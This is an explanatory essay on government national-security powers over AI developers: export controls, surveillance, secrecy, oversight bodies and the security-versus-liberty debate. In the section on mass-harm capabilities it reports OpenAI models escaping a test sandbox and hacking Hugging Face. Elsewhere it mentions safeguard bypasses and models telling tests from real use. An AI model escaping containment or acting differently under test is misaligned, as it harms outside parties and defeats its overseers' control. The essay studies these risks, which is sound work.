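# National-security powers over AI: containing AI risks without unchecked government authority

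## What national-security powers over AI are, and what risks they are meant to contain

National-security powers over artificial intelligence (AI) are legal authorities that a government uses, on national-security grounds, to control AI companies, monitor people or keep its own activities secret. They usually carry fewer duties to consult the public, explain decisions or face appeals than other government powers do. Many predate today's AI chatbots. Two important US examples are the 2018 export-control statute and Section 702, a 2008 law that lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US providers without individual warrants.

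On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Press reports summarised in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traced the order to a warning that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the technique was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws, and that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

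### Three kinds of power

The order to Anthropic is an example of power over developers, the companies that train frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). Officials can block a release or a sale, order a developer to change something, compel it to supply a service, or exclude it from government business. The Pentagon chose exclusion in March 2026, when it labelled Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk after tense talks over how the military could use the company's AI. Anthropic sued, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

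Such a power can influence developers even when nobody invokes it. An executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 only asked developers to accept voluntary government oversight of new models before release. Yet that same month OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said it would share its new GPT-5.6 Sol only with some companies that the administration had approved. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a remark by Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House AI task force, that the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Cato warns that this could amount to jawboning, in which officials threaten sanctions to get a nominally voluntary agreement.

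Surveillance powers let agencies collect and search communications, usually without the person's knowledge. Under Section 702, US providers must hand over the messages of foreigners abroad whom the government targets, including messages Americans send them. Applied to AI, these powers would be used to catch people using a model to plan an attack. Developers already hold much of the relevant material. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days to study attempts to break its safeguards, and before the June order ended, it agreed, among other steps, to inform the government of malicious activity. The government can therefore monitor a developer's customers by pressuring the developer, without using any surveillance law.

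Secrecy powers rest on classification. An official marks information as damaging to national security if released, and then only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it. Passing it to anyone else can be a crime. The marking can cover a programme's existence as well as its results. Secrecy can protect the public, since attackers could use a published list of the software flaws a model has found to choose targets. But it also prevents outsiders from seeing what the government does. Patel (2025), in the legal website Lawfare, describes US security agencies as racing to build AI into their work, most of which takes place in classified settings. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls the result a "double black box", meaning hard-to-explain AI inside a secret decision process. She discusses the idea in Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025), *The Double Black Box*.

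### How ordinary safety regulation differs

A regulator of cars or medicines works mostly in the open. Under section 553 of the US *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, an agency that wants to make a rule must publish the proposal and the legal authority for it, let interested people comment, and issue a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, and any interested person may petition for its repeal. Other sections let people harmed by a decision challenge it in court.

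Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs rule-making, does not apply to a "military or foreign affairs function". Congress went further for export controls. The 2018 statute (reproduced on GovInfo) exempts them from the Act's sections on rule-making and judicial review, apart from two stated exceptions. The President must still explain proposed changes to the export regulations to two committees of Congress in advance, but on its face this duty does not extend to a letter to a single company.

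Officials defend exemptions like these on grounds of speed and secrecy. An agency that has just learned how to turn a public model into a hacking tool cannot spend a month collecting comments while the vulnerability remains, and a full public explanation might teach others the technique. But the need for speed is a weak excuse for giving no reasons. Section 553 lets an agency skip notice and comment for good cause, as long as it includes that finding and a brief statement of reasons in the rule. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has urged them to follow the normal process wherever appropriate, even when the military and foreign-affairs exemption would excuse them. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle because the reason itself is sometimes the dangerous information.

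Ordinary regulators also act against single companies, for instance by recalling a product, but they do so under criteria published in advance, and the company can appeal. The Cato Institute argues that the US executive has accepted no such limits for AI, and can pull a model from the market without meeting a threshold, publishing its reasoning or allowing an appeal. Some of this is overstated. The June letter cited two legal provisions, and Anthropic has gone to court over the Pentagon's label, as has a customer with employees in Canada over the export order. The complaint about missing criteria and reasons is harder to answer, because a company that does not know what it did wrong has little to argue in court. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process, set out in statute and based on technical facts. The company and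 its critics in government therefore disagree more about how officials should use such a power than about whether it should exist.

Monitoring and secrecy powers differ even more from ordinary regulation. A factory owner knows when an inspector has visited, but a person whose messages an agency has read under Section 702 will seldom find out, and so has nothing to appeal. If a programme is classified, there may be no published rule for anyone to comment on.

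### The risks

Misuse by criminals and hostile states is the risk with the most evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, reports that criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI in cybersecurity remains unsettled, which matters for any power to block models because a block can also take them away from defenders. On 26 June, before it lifted the whole order, the Commerce Department restored Mythos to a set of US organisations that, in Anthropic's words, "operate and defend critical infrastructure".

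Stealing an AI model means stealing its weights. Today's AI models are neural networks, which are made up of many simple connected units, and each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model on their own computers. Customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, so the developer can watch for abuse and cut them off. Some developers publish their weights. Bengio and colleagues write that nobody can recall a published model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where no one is monitoring. The same would be true of a stolen model.

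AI systems can cause harm without anyone intending it. They still invent facts, write faulty code and give misleading advice, and AI agents, which act on their own for long stretches, leave people less time to step in. Bengio and colleagues judge that current techniques cannot reduce failure rates to the level many high-stakes settings require. This limitation affects governments that use AI as well as the companies they supervise.

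Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that systems at that time lacked the capabilities for it, but found that models were getting better at telling a test from real use. That judgement is now dated. The Cato Institute refers to reports that the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, is investigating OpenAI over a loss-of-control incident that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Bengio and colleagues meant something more drastic, a system outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A less severe incident can still give a government reason to want a way to stop a system quickly.

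The remaining risk is misuse by the government itself. Officials could punish a developer for opinions in its model's output, search the messages of political opponents, or hide a faulty system by classifying it. Cato particularly fears that a president could sanction a company for being "too woke" and call it a safety measure. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that governments must not adopt powerful AI without strong safeguards for constitutional rights (Richman 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans' Rights from Government AI*).

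Because of this risk, a power that nobody checks can reduce both safety and freedom instead of trading one for the other. An official who acts on a mistaken claim may leave the defenders of a power grid without the tools they need, and a secret system may keep making errors because no outsider is allowed to examine it. But leaving the government without powers would not remove the other risks, and private companies would then decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

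### Who holds the powers and who checks them

In the United States a handful of bodies come up again and again:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls. It decides which goods, software and technology need a licence before they go abroad or to foreign nationals.
- The Pentagon, or Department of Defense, buys and uses AI for the armed forces and can shut a supplier out of its contracts.
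- The Director of National Intelligence oversees the country's intelligence agencies and advises the president on intelligence.
- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a panel of federal judges who supervise foreign-intelligence surveillance, mostly in secret and mostly after hearing only the government. It can also hear an outside lawyer, known as an amicus. One such lawyer drew its attention to the danger that vetting people at the border would expose Americans' identities, and limits followed, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog.
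- Inspectors general are officials inside agencies who audit them and investigate wrongdoing. They report to the head of the agency and to Congress.
- The House and Senate intelligence committees receive classified briefings and can change the law, but their members often cannot tell the public what they have learned.
- The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews counter-terrorism programmes for their effect on privacy and civil liberties.

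The regular federal courts also hear challenges to security measures, and they tend to defer to the executive, meaning that they accept its judgement instead of forming their own. Judges have some reason to defer, since officials see intelligence that judges do not and a wrong ruling could lead to deaths. But if a court defers completely, it reaches the same result whether the security justification is true or false. It then makes no difference in court whether the justification is checkable, meaning that someone independent, with access to the evidence, could find it to be wrong.

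The government sometimes asks courts for more than deference. In May 2026 Abhishek Kambli, a Justice Department lawyer defending orders against law firms, argued that courts may not review the president's decisions on security clearances at all. Several of the firms had investigated or sued President Trump. A judge asked whether a Democratic president could strip the clearance of every lawyer who represents a Republican. Kambli agreed that no court could review that either, and said the remedies were impeachment, elections and new legislation, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. A trial judge, Amir Ali, had already taken the opposite view in December 2025, when he reviewed the case of Mark Zaid, a national-security lawyer who had lost a clearance by presidential order, and restored it. The government's appeal in that case went before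 the same three judges who heard Kambli's argument, according to Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*.

Congress also has a blunter tool, the sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Section 702 has one, and in April 2026 Congress had to renew the law or let it expire. Such a deadline gives a power's supporters a reason to show what it has achieved. A PCLOB staff report issued that month found that almost two-thirds of the President's Daily Brief, the morning intelligence summary, contained Section 702 information in 2025.

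Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, criticised the report because of who was left at PCLOB to issue it. He said in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) that President Trump had illegally fired board members and left only a former Trump appointee, who was now calling for more warrantless spying. A spokesperson replied that the staff reports were professional work under rules the board had adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum. The staff have, however, criticised the FBI in another report, which found that the bureau's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and clarity, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press* page.

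The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended the board that became PCLOB because, it wrote, a shift of power to the government "calls for an enhanced system of checks and balances", a passage quoted in a court document in *Travis LeBlanc v. United States*. PCLOB cannot currently act as a board, however. It needs at least three members to conduct business, as the fired member Travis LeBlanc explained to Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers*, and in late November 2026 its news page named only one, Beth Williams. LeBlanc and another fired member, Edward Felten, won in a district court in May 2025. The government appealed, and the Office of Senator Ron Wyden announced a brief supporting the two men in *Wyden Leads 11 Members of Congress Urging Appeals Court to Uphold Independence* (2025). In November 2026 their lawyer was still arguing before the appeals court that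 Congress had meant to keep the board independent of the president, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*.

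## Whether security and liberty can be weighed against each other

How much oversight a national-security power needs depends partly on how well officials would use it without any. People who debate this usually picture a balance between security and liberty. Most of the theory comes from the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when governments expanded detention and surveillance to fight terrorism. Its main claims are about governments and courts in any emergency, so they are relevant to AI too.

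### The trade-off thesis

Two US law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, make the best-known case for trusting the executive. Posner and Vermeule (2007), in *Terror in the Balance*, reason roughly as follows:

1. Beyond a certain point, a government can gain more security only by giving up some liberty.
2. Governments make mistakes in choosing that point, but the mistakes do not lean in one direction, and governments do no worse in emergencies than in normal times.
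3. Judges would not choose better.
4. Courts should therefore accept the government's choice so long as it has any rational basis.

A Pareto frontier, an idea from economics, is the set of arrangements in which nobody can get more of one good without losing some of another. Suppose an AI developer keeps its customers' conversations for a year, but investigators looking for misuse never need anything older than a month. Deleting the older records gives customers more privacy without reducing security. The developer is then on the frontier, because deleting records any sooner would let some attackers escape. If the threat grows, extra security becomes worth more, and a rational government gives up some liberty to get it, then restores it when the threat shrinks.

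Posner and Vermeule call a government "rational" and "well-functioning" if it makes no systematic errors of thinking, tries to maximise the welfare of the whole population, and is as willing to restore liberty after an emergency as to restrict it at the start. Critics object that frightened officials overrate security. In passages reprinted in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), Posner and Vermeule answer that fear can also improve decisions by overcoming inertia, and that nobody can shield any group of decision-makers, including judges, from panic without unacceptable drawbacks. Judges also have less information and expertise than officials. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that the argument is about averages, so a critic would have to show that judges tend to make things better, not just that the government has made a few bad decisions.

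Posner and Vermeule accept that a government can sometimes gain security without giving up liberty, but they think advanced democracies rarely miss such chances. Macdonald (2009), in *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy*, finds this too optimistic. As many as nine million shipping containers were entering the United States each year, and officials left 95% of them uninspected. Inspections cost money and slow trade, but they don't reduce anyone's civil liberties. A government could likewise help developers protect their model weights from theft without reading anyone's messages.

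Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, replies that such examples show only that some policies have not yet reached the frontier, which is consistent with the thesis. That is correct, but it makes the frontier less useful as an argument for deference. If a policy falls short of the frontier, a court could increase liberty without reducing security by striking it down. The case for deference therefore depends almost entirely on the claims about how governments and judges behave.

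Vermeule gives a similar answer to critics who define one of the two goods as part of the other. Michaelsen (2006), in *Balancing Civil Liberties Against National Security*, argues that liberty and security reinforce each other and so cannot logically be balanced. Drawing on Locke and Rousseau, he holds that a state gets its legitimacy from free individuals, and that a policy that disregards their rights cannot claim to protect those rights. Meisels (2005), in *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*, also rejects the balance, but on the opposite ground that safety comes before liberty because people set up a state to be safe. Neither definition removes the practical choice, since the developer in the example still has to decide how long to keep the records.

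### Waldron's objections

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron published the most influential criticism of the balance, "Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance", in 2003, four years before Posner and Vermeule's book. He argued that the image of a balance hides several questions that a government ought to answer before it takes a new power. He did not claim that liberty must always win.

One question is whether rights can be added up at all. Waldron, in *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*, a later collection that includes the essay, writes that commitment to a right means being willing to forgo the extra safety that infringing it might bring. If a right gives way whenever the benefits of infringing it outweigh the harms, it isn't functioning as a right. He allows that a very great increase in danger can justify rethinking some rights, though not the ban on torture. Safety may itself be a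 right, in which case one right may have to yield to another. In that case, Meisels explains, the government has to say whose rights are in conflict and show that the restriction would make people substantially safer.

Defenders of balancing answer that everyone does it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The War on Terror and Measuring the Threat* suggests that people disagree about security measures mainly because they disagree about how large the threat is. This reply has some force for AI, because a credible risk of catastrophe could be the very great danger that Waldron has in mind. His objection therefore raises the standard of proof for a new power but does not rule it out.

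Waldron also asks who loses liberty and who gains security. A driver who has to wear a seatbelt loses a little freedom and gains safety in return. Airport checks are similar, since every passenger queues and every passenger is safer. But when nervous passengers have Muslim men removed from a flight, the men lose liberty and other people gain whatever security there is. In a review for The New York Review of Books, Waldron credited the lawyer David Cole with seeing this early. Cole had written about the thousands of young men of Arab and Muslim descent whom the Justice Department detained in 2001 and 2002. Some people lose safety as well as liberty. In July 2005, London police looking for terrorists shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent Brazilian electrician.

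AI powers also differ in who bears the burden. A safeguard that makes a model refuse dangerous requests from everyone burdens all users, as the airport queue burdens all passengers. An export order that restricts foreign persons, as the June order to Anthropic did by its terms, burdens people who have no vote in the country that issues it.

Posner and Vermeule call a version of this objection the democratic failure theory, in which a majority gets the government to provide security by burdening a minority. They reply that majorities could just as easily push for too much liberty, and that close judicial review becomes too burdensome in an emergency. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that governments will always produce too much security overall, but Waldron's complaint is about fairness. Even a government that provided the right total amount of security could have done so by taking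 liberty from people who get none of the benefit.

Waldron's third worry is that less liberty generally means more government power, which he writes is "seldom ever used only for the purposes for which it is given" (quoted in Meisels). A supporter of the trade-off could count abuse among the harms to be weighed. But the government in Posner and Vermeule's model aims at everyone's welfare, so it would not spy on its opponents or punish a developer for its political opinions. They acknowledge that real governments fall short of the model, but argue that emergencies do not make governments worse and that courts cannot repair the damage. Waldron fears that an emergency gives more power to officials who were never wholly trustworthy.

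Finally, some measures only look protective. Officials may adopt them because they feel they have to do something after an attack, or because they want to calm an angry public. Waldron accepts neither as a reason to restrict liberty. The vagueness of the word "security" makes such measures easier to defend. In *Safety and Security*, Waldron notes that writers carefully specify which liberties they mean but not what they mean by "security." An official who invokes security to justify an AI measure might mean protection from hackers or from loss of control, and a measure that helps with one may do nothing for the other.

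### Powers that cost liberty and add no security

A government power can take away liberty without making anyone safer, but people who think only of a trade-off tend to assume that whenever someone loses liberty, someone else becomes safer.

After September 2001 the British Parliament let the government detain indefinitely, without trial, foreign nationals it suspected of terrorism. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that this breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Most of the judges accepted the government's view that an emergency threatened the life of the nation, although several had doubts. They objected to the measure because the government did not lock up British citizens it suspected of the same thing, which they took to show that detaining the foreigners was not strictly necessary.

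Macdonald treats the case as one in which the government could have restored people's liberty without reducing security. A sceptic might say that the judges found only an inconsistency, and that perhaps the government should have detained the British suspects too. But the government had chosen not to, which suggests it thought other methods would be enough.

Posner and Vermeule ask why a government would ever adopt restrictions it did not need. Macdonald finds an answer in what the Prime Minister and the Home Secretary said after the ruling. Both stressed that they did not want to be accused of having failed to do more if an attack succeeded. Voters will blame a minister for an attack, but few will blame one for detaining a foreigner needlessly. Ministers therefore have an incentive to err towards too much restriction, a bias that Posner and Vermeule say does not exist. In *Terror Conflated*,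 a critical review of their book, Ni Aolain reaches the same conclusion by comparing several countries, and adds that emergencies give officials a chance to win powers they already wanted.

As a counterexample, Posner and Vermeule describe "libertarian panics", in which civil-liberties groups exaggerate the danger of a measure. The American Civil Liberties Union attacked section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act, which let courts order businesses to hand over records in security investigations. According to Posner and Vermeule, grand juries had long been able to demand such records without a judge's supervision, so the law may have protected people better than before. The example shows that campaigners can be wrong about a power, but it is weaker evidence about the officials who hold the power, because their incentives are different.

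Posner and Vermeule also doubt that many policies harm both liberty and security, because civil-liberties groups and security hawks would join forces against such policies and seldom do. Even if this test works for public laws, it cannot work for a secret programme, because groups cannot campaign against a measure they don't know about.

A measure can even reduce security. The FBI uses national security letters to demand records without first asking a judge. It made about 8,500 such requests in 2000 and 56,000 in 2004. In December 2003, after a tip about a New Year's Eve attack in Las Vegas, it used the letters to seek casinos' guest lists. Macdonald asks whether a stricter legal test would have made the FBI more effective by forcing it to concentrate on better leads. He does not prove that it would have, but the possibility shows why we should count only a measure's net gain in security,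 subtracting any attacks it causes from those it stops. The June export order raised the same problem because it temporarily left defenders of critical infrastructure without Mythos.

The image of a pair of scales has absurd implications if taken literally. In a 2006 book, the judge Richard Posner used the image to argue that the attacks of 2001 had made security weigh more and that the law had to restore the balance. Macdonald argues that if the liberty side is already too heavy, removing some liberty brings the scales closer to level even when it makes nobody safer. By the same reasoning, a measure that added liberty without reducing security would be a mistake. The frontier model avoids this absurdity, because it implies that a government should always accept a gain in one good that can be had without reducing the other.

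The British case also bears on whether judges can do better than officials. The Lords compared how the government treated two groups of suspects and saw that its reasons did not fit the difference in treatment. They could do this without knowing more about terrorism than the Home Secretary did. The lawyer Mark Davies, whose review of *Terror in the Balance* Macdonald discusses, wants courts to review security measures as they review other decisions by government agencies. He thinks this would make the agencies perform better and cites the case of Brandon Mayfield. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears mostly from the government, approved surveillance of Mayfield after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004. The FBI later admitted that no real evidence linked him to the bombings.

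One good ruling does not show that judges help on average. Ni Aolain proposes a compromise in which courts may reasonably defer to the government close to the event but should examine its decisions more strictly as time passes. After several years, officials can no longer plead a lack of time, and courts have a record to examine.

### A worked example

Suppose a new power over AI developers cuts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points but raises the yearly chance of grave abuse by the state, such as a government using the power to silence its opponents, by 0.4 points. Both figures are made up for illustration.

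If the catastrophe would do harm *C* and the abuse would do harm *A*, then in an average year the power prevents harm of 0.005 × *C* and causes harm of 0.004 × *A*. The power is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes, which is true when *A* is less than 1.25 × *C*. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should therefore accept the power.

Now suppose that the danger lasts three years, perhaps because developers then find reliable safeguards, but the power stays in force for 20. The benefit adds up to 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 points and the added risk of abuse to 20 × 0.4 = 8 points. The power is now worth having only if abuse is less than 1.5 ÷ 8, or about 0.19, times as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who thinks abuse is a fifth as bad should reject the power.

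| Years the power lasts (danger lasts 3) | Catastrophe risk removed | Abuse risk added | Worth having if abuse is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 1.2 points | 1.25 times as bad |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 2 points | 0.75 times as bad |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 4 points | 0.38 times as bad |
| 20 | 1.5 points | 8 points | 0.19 times as bad |

How long the power lasts matters more here than how good it is. Doubling the yearly benefit, or halving the yearly risk of abuse, would raise the 20-year threshold only to about 0.38, and doing both would raise it to 0.75. Ending the power after three years brings the threshold back to 1.25 with no other improvement. Someone who considers the two harms equal should want the power to end within three years and nine months.

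The threshold changes because the powers outlast the danger. If the danger also lasted 20 years, the threshold would be 1.25 again. Much therefore depends on whether emergency powers do outlast their emergencies. Posner and Vermeule deny that they do in the United States, while Ni Aolain considers this pattern one of the most consistent findings in the research.

The sum combines all harm into a single total, which leaves out Waldron's point that some people may bear all of the abuse while others get the protection. It counts only grave abuse, not ordinary harms such as delayed products and lost privacy. It also assumes that the yearly risks stay the same, although officials may find new uses for a power the longer they hold it. Nor does it account for irreversible harm, which could come from a catastrophe or from a government that used the power to stay in office. Other omissions favour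 the power. If it were still in force, it might contain a later danger that nobody foresaw, and its benefit would then continue beyond three years.

Weighing a new power's security benefits against the liberty it takes away also means comparing it with doing nothing, when the real alternative may be a measure that protects people nearly as well and restricts liberty less. The political scientist Louise Richardson argued in Harvard Magazine's *Counterterrorism and Democracy* (2009) that the most effective ways to fight terrorism involve no important trade-off with democratic principles. If that holds for AI, officials should exhaust such measures before they ask for the new power.

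The benefit of a power, meaning how far it reduces the risk of catastrophe, is the hardest number to obtain. Estimates will often rest on intelligence that only the government holds, and the officials who hold it may also be the ones asking for the power. Sagar (2009), in *Who Holds the Balance*, warns that the executive's control over secrets can prevent outsiders from judging such decisions even afterwards. An outsider who cannot see the evidence cannot tell whether the true reduction is 0.5 points a year or 0.05, but for a power that ended when the danger did, the threshold would be 1.25 in the first case and 0.125 in the second.

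## Whether stronger state powers would make AI safer

People who want stronger state powers over AI point to the harm the technology could do if nobody controlled it. Their opponents fear that officials would use those powers, and AI itself, to control everyone else. The protection argument, in favour of stronger powers, goes roughly like this:

1. Some AI capabilities could cause harm on a mass scale.
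2. Developers' incentives do not lead them to contain these capabilities.
3. Only a state can learn of secret threats and compel everyone involved to act.
4. The state therefore needs stronger powers over AI.

### Capabilities that could cause mass harm

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black one only by luck.

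Nuclear weapons could have been such a technology. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make one with only glass, metal and a battery. Any capable science student could then have destroyed a city. The discoverer could hardly have kept the method secret, because persuading colleagues not to publish would have meant telling them why.

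His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has these features:

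- States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to commit a crime, even one that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

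Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could be too much for such a world.

| Bostrom's label | What goes wrong | His example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating | Nuclear arsenals that reward whichever side strikes first | Global governance |
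| Type 2b | Very many people gain from slightly harmful acts, and the harm adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, sometimes with closer policing |
| Type 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated people miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, provided that others are cautious too |

AI could fit more than one row. A model that showed anyone how to start a pandemic would make mass destruction easy. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, under Type 2a. A leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take bigger risks.

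The case for preventive policing rests on how few people it would take to cause a disaster. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use an easy weapon of mass destruction and could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. Halving their number would help little, because nobody knows, to within several powers of ten, how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, and halving a number moves it by only 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over three powers of ten, halving the number of attackers has about a one in ten chance of preventing that devastation. Over six powers, the chance is about one in twenty. Bostrom gives the same range, 5% to 10%. He concludes that for this kind of danger, police would have to stop attackers before they act.

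The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving the world towards such a situation and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom considers his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if the hypothesis is true, AI may not be the black ball.

More direct evidence about AI comes from 2026, when Anthropic gave its Mythos model to about 50 partners. They used it to find more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown software flaws, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). Mozilla used it to fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Mythos could also write working attacks on its own, so attackers could have done widespread damage if they had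 gotten it before the defenders did.

In mid-2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI had prompted the models to attempt complex attacks and had left off the safeguards that normally stop customers from using them this way. The company called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Admits Its AI Model Hacked Hugging Face During a Security Test*. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told IT Brew in *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that OpenAI had perhaps been "a little sloppy" with its tests, but he also saw a real potential for further incidents.

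According to Shea-Blymyer, better isolation might have prevented the episode. It still shows that AI can harm an outside organisation without anyone intending it. But Hugging Face found no sign that the models had tampered with anything it offers the public, and the damage was far below Bostrom's threshold. There is therefore good evidence that AI can do serious harm, but mass harm remains a forecast. The lack of proof does not make that forecast unreasonable, since a government that waited for proof might not get it until the catastrophe happened.

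### Whether developers will contain the danger themselves

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, repeats the common criticism that developers decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough, and too often put profit first. Outside researchers typically get involved only after something has gone wrong. The Pentagon, by contrast, stations its own staff in weapons contractors' factories while work is under way.

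Competition can also push a developer that cares about safety to take risks. If its managers believe a reckless rival is close behind, they may release a model early because they think the world would be worse off if the rival won.

Yet developers have held models back. From April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos to approved security partners, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI also restricted GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, because of the biological risk. Companies also have selfish reasons to hold models back, since a disaster could ruin their reputations and bring lawsuits or tougher laws.

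Defenders of state power can reply that voluntary restraint has to work at every developer. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Bostrom argues more generally that when enough people can each take an action alone, somebody almost certainly will.

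Any one government's power over AI is limited. R&D World reports that Google and two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, all released models with open weights within about three weeks in April 2026. The US government can keep the Chinese models off government devices, but it can't recall them.

Ordinary regulation may be enough to address bad incentives. The *Framework* proposes that federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level, and place independent examiners inside the companies. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, demanded mandatory independent testing, mandatory disclosure of security incidents, and international cooperation. A legislature could enact all the domestic measures with public rules and a right of appeal. The protection argument therefore justifies national-security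 powers only if its third premise holds.

### What only a state can do

Intelligence agencies can learn that a foreign government is planning to steal a model or use one in an attack. A developer would seldom know this, and an agency might not be able to tell one without exposing its source. A state can also compel people to act, which no developer can do to its rivals.

But the companies often know more than the state. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI, and its co-founder suspected a leading developer because the attack was so sophisticated. OpenAI then disclosed that its own models were responsible, so no spy agency had to uncover any of this. The public learned of OpenAI's role only some days after Hugging Face announced the hack, however, and a less willing company might have said nothing. Requiring companies to disclose such incidents would deal with that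 problem without giving the government any secret powers.

The case for state involvement is stronger when the aim is to prevent the theft of AI models. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the U.S. government must treat the security of leading AI developers as a national-security responsibility rather than a private business decision. A company deciding how much to spend on security will mainly consider its own losses, but other people could suffer far more if a hostile government ran the stolen model. Few companies could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service without government help.

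State protection could also lead to intrusive vetting of employees and bring officials closer to the weights. Grogan (2026) observes in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government that holds a model's weights can use it without depending on the supplier's policies, which he sees as an advantage for the government. Defenders of this view can add that elected officials, not companies, should decide how the armed forces operate. A critic would answer that a supplier's refusal is sometimes a useful check on those officials. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about who should decide how the military uses a model.

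Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" would give the state much more power to compel people. Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to an official, who could question the wearer or send police. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world at about $140 per person a year would cost less than 1% of global output.

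He describes the system to show what full protection might require, and does not say that governments should build it. He argues for preparing early because a scientific paper might turn out to contain an easy method of mass destruction, and a popular blogger might explain it to the public within days. A government that only then began to build a surveillance system would be too late. It could instead build the system in advance and leave most of it unused.

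Bostrom admits that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch the system on. He suggests designing it so that several independent bodies must approve any use. He also thinks that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the danger of totalitarianism if it made a more reckless project in a crisis unnecessary. That is possible, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is, and the same reasoning could justify almost any power that a worse government might want.

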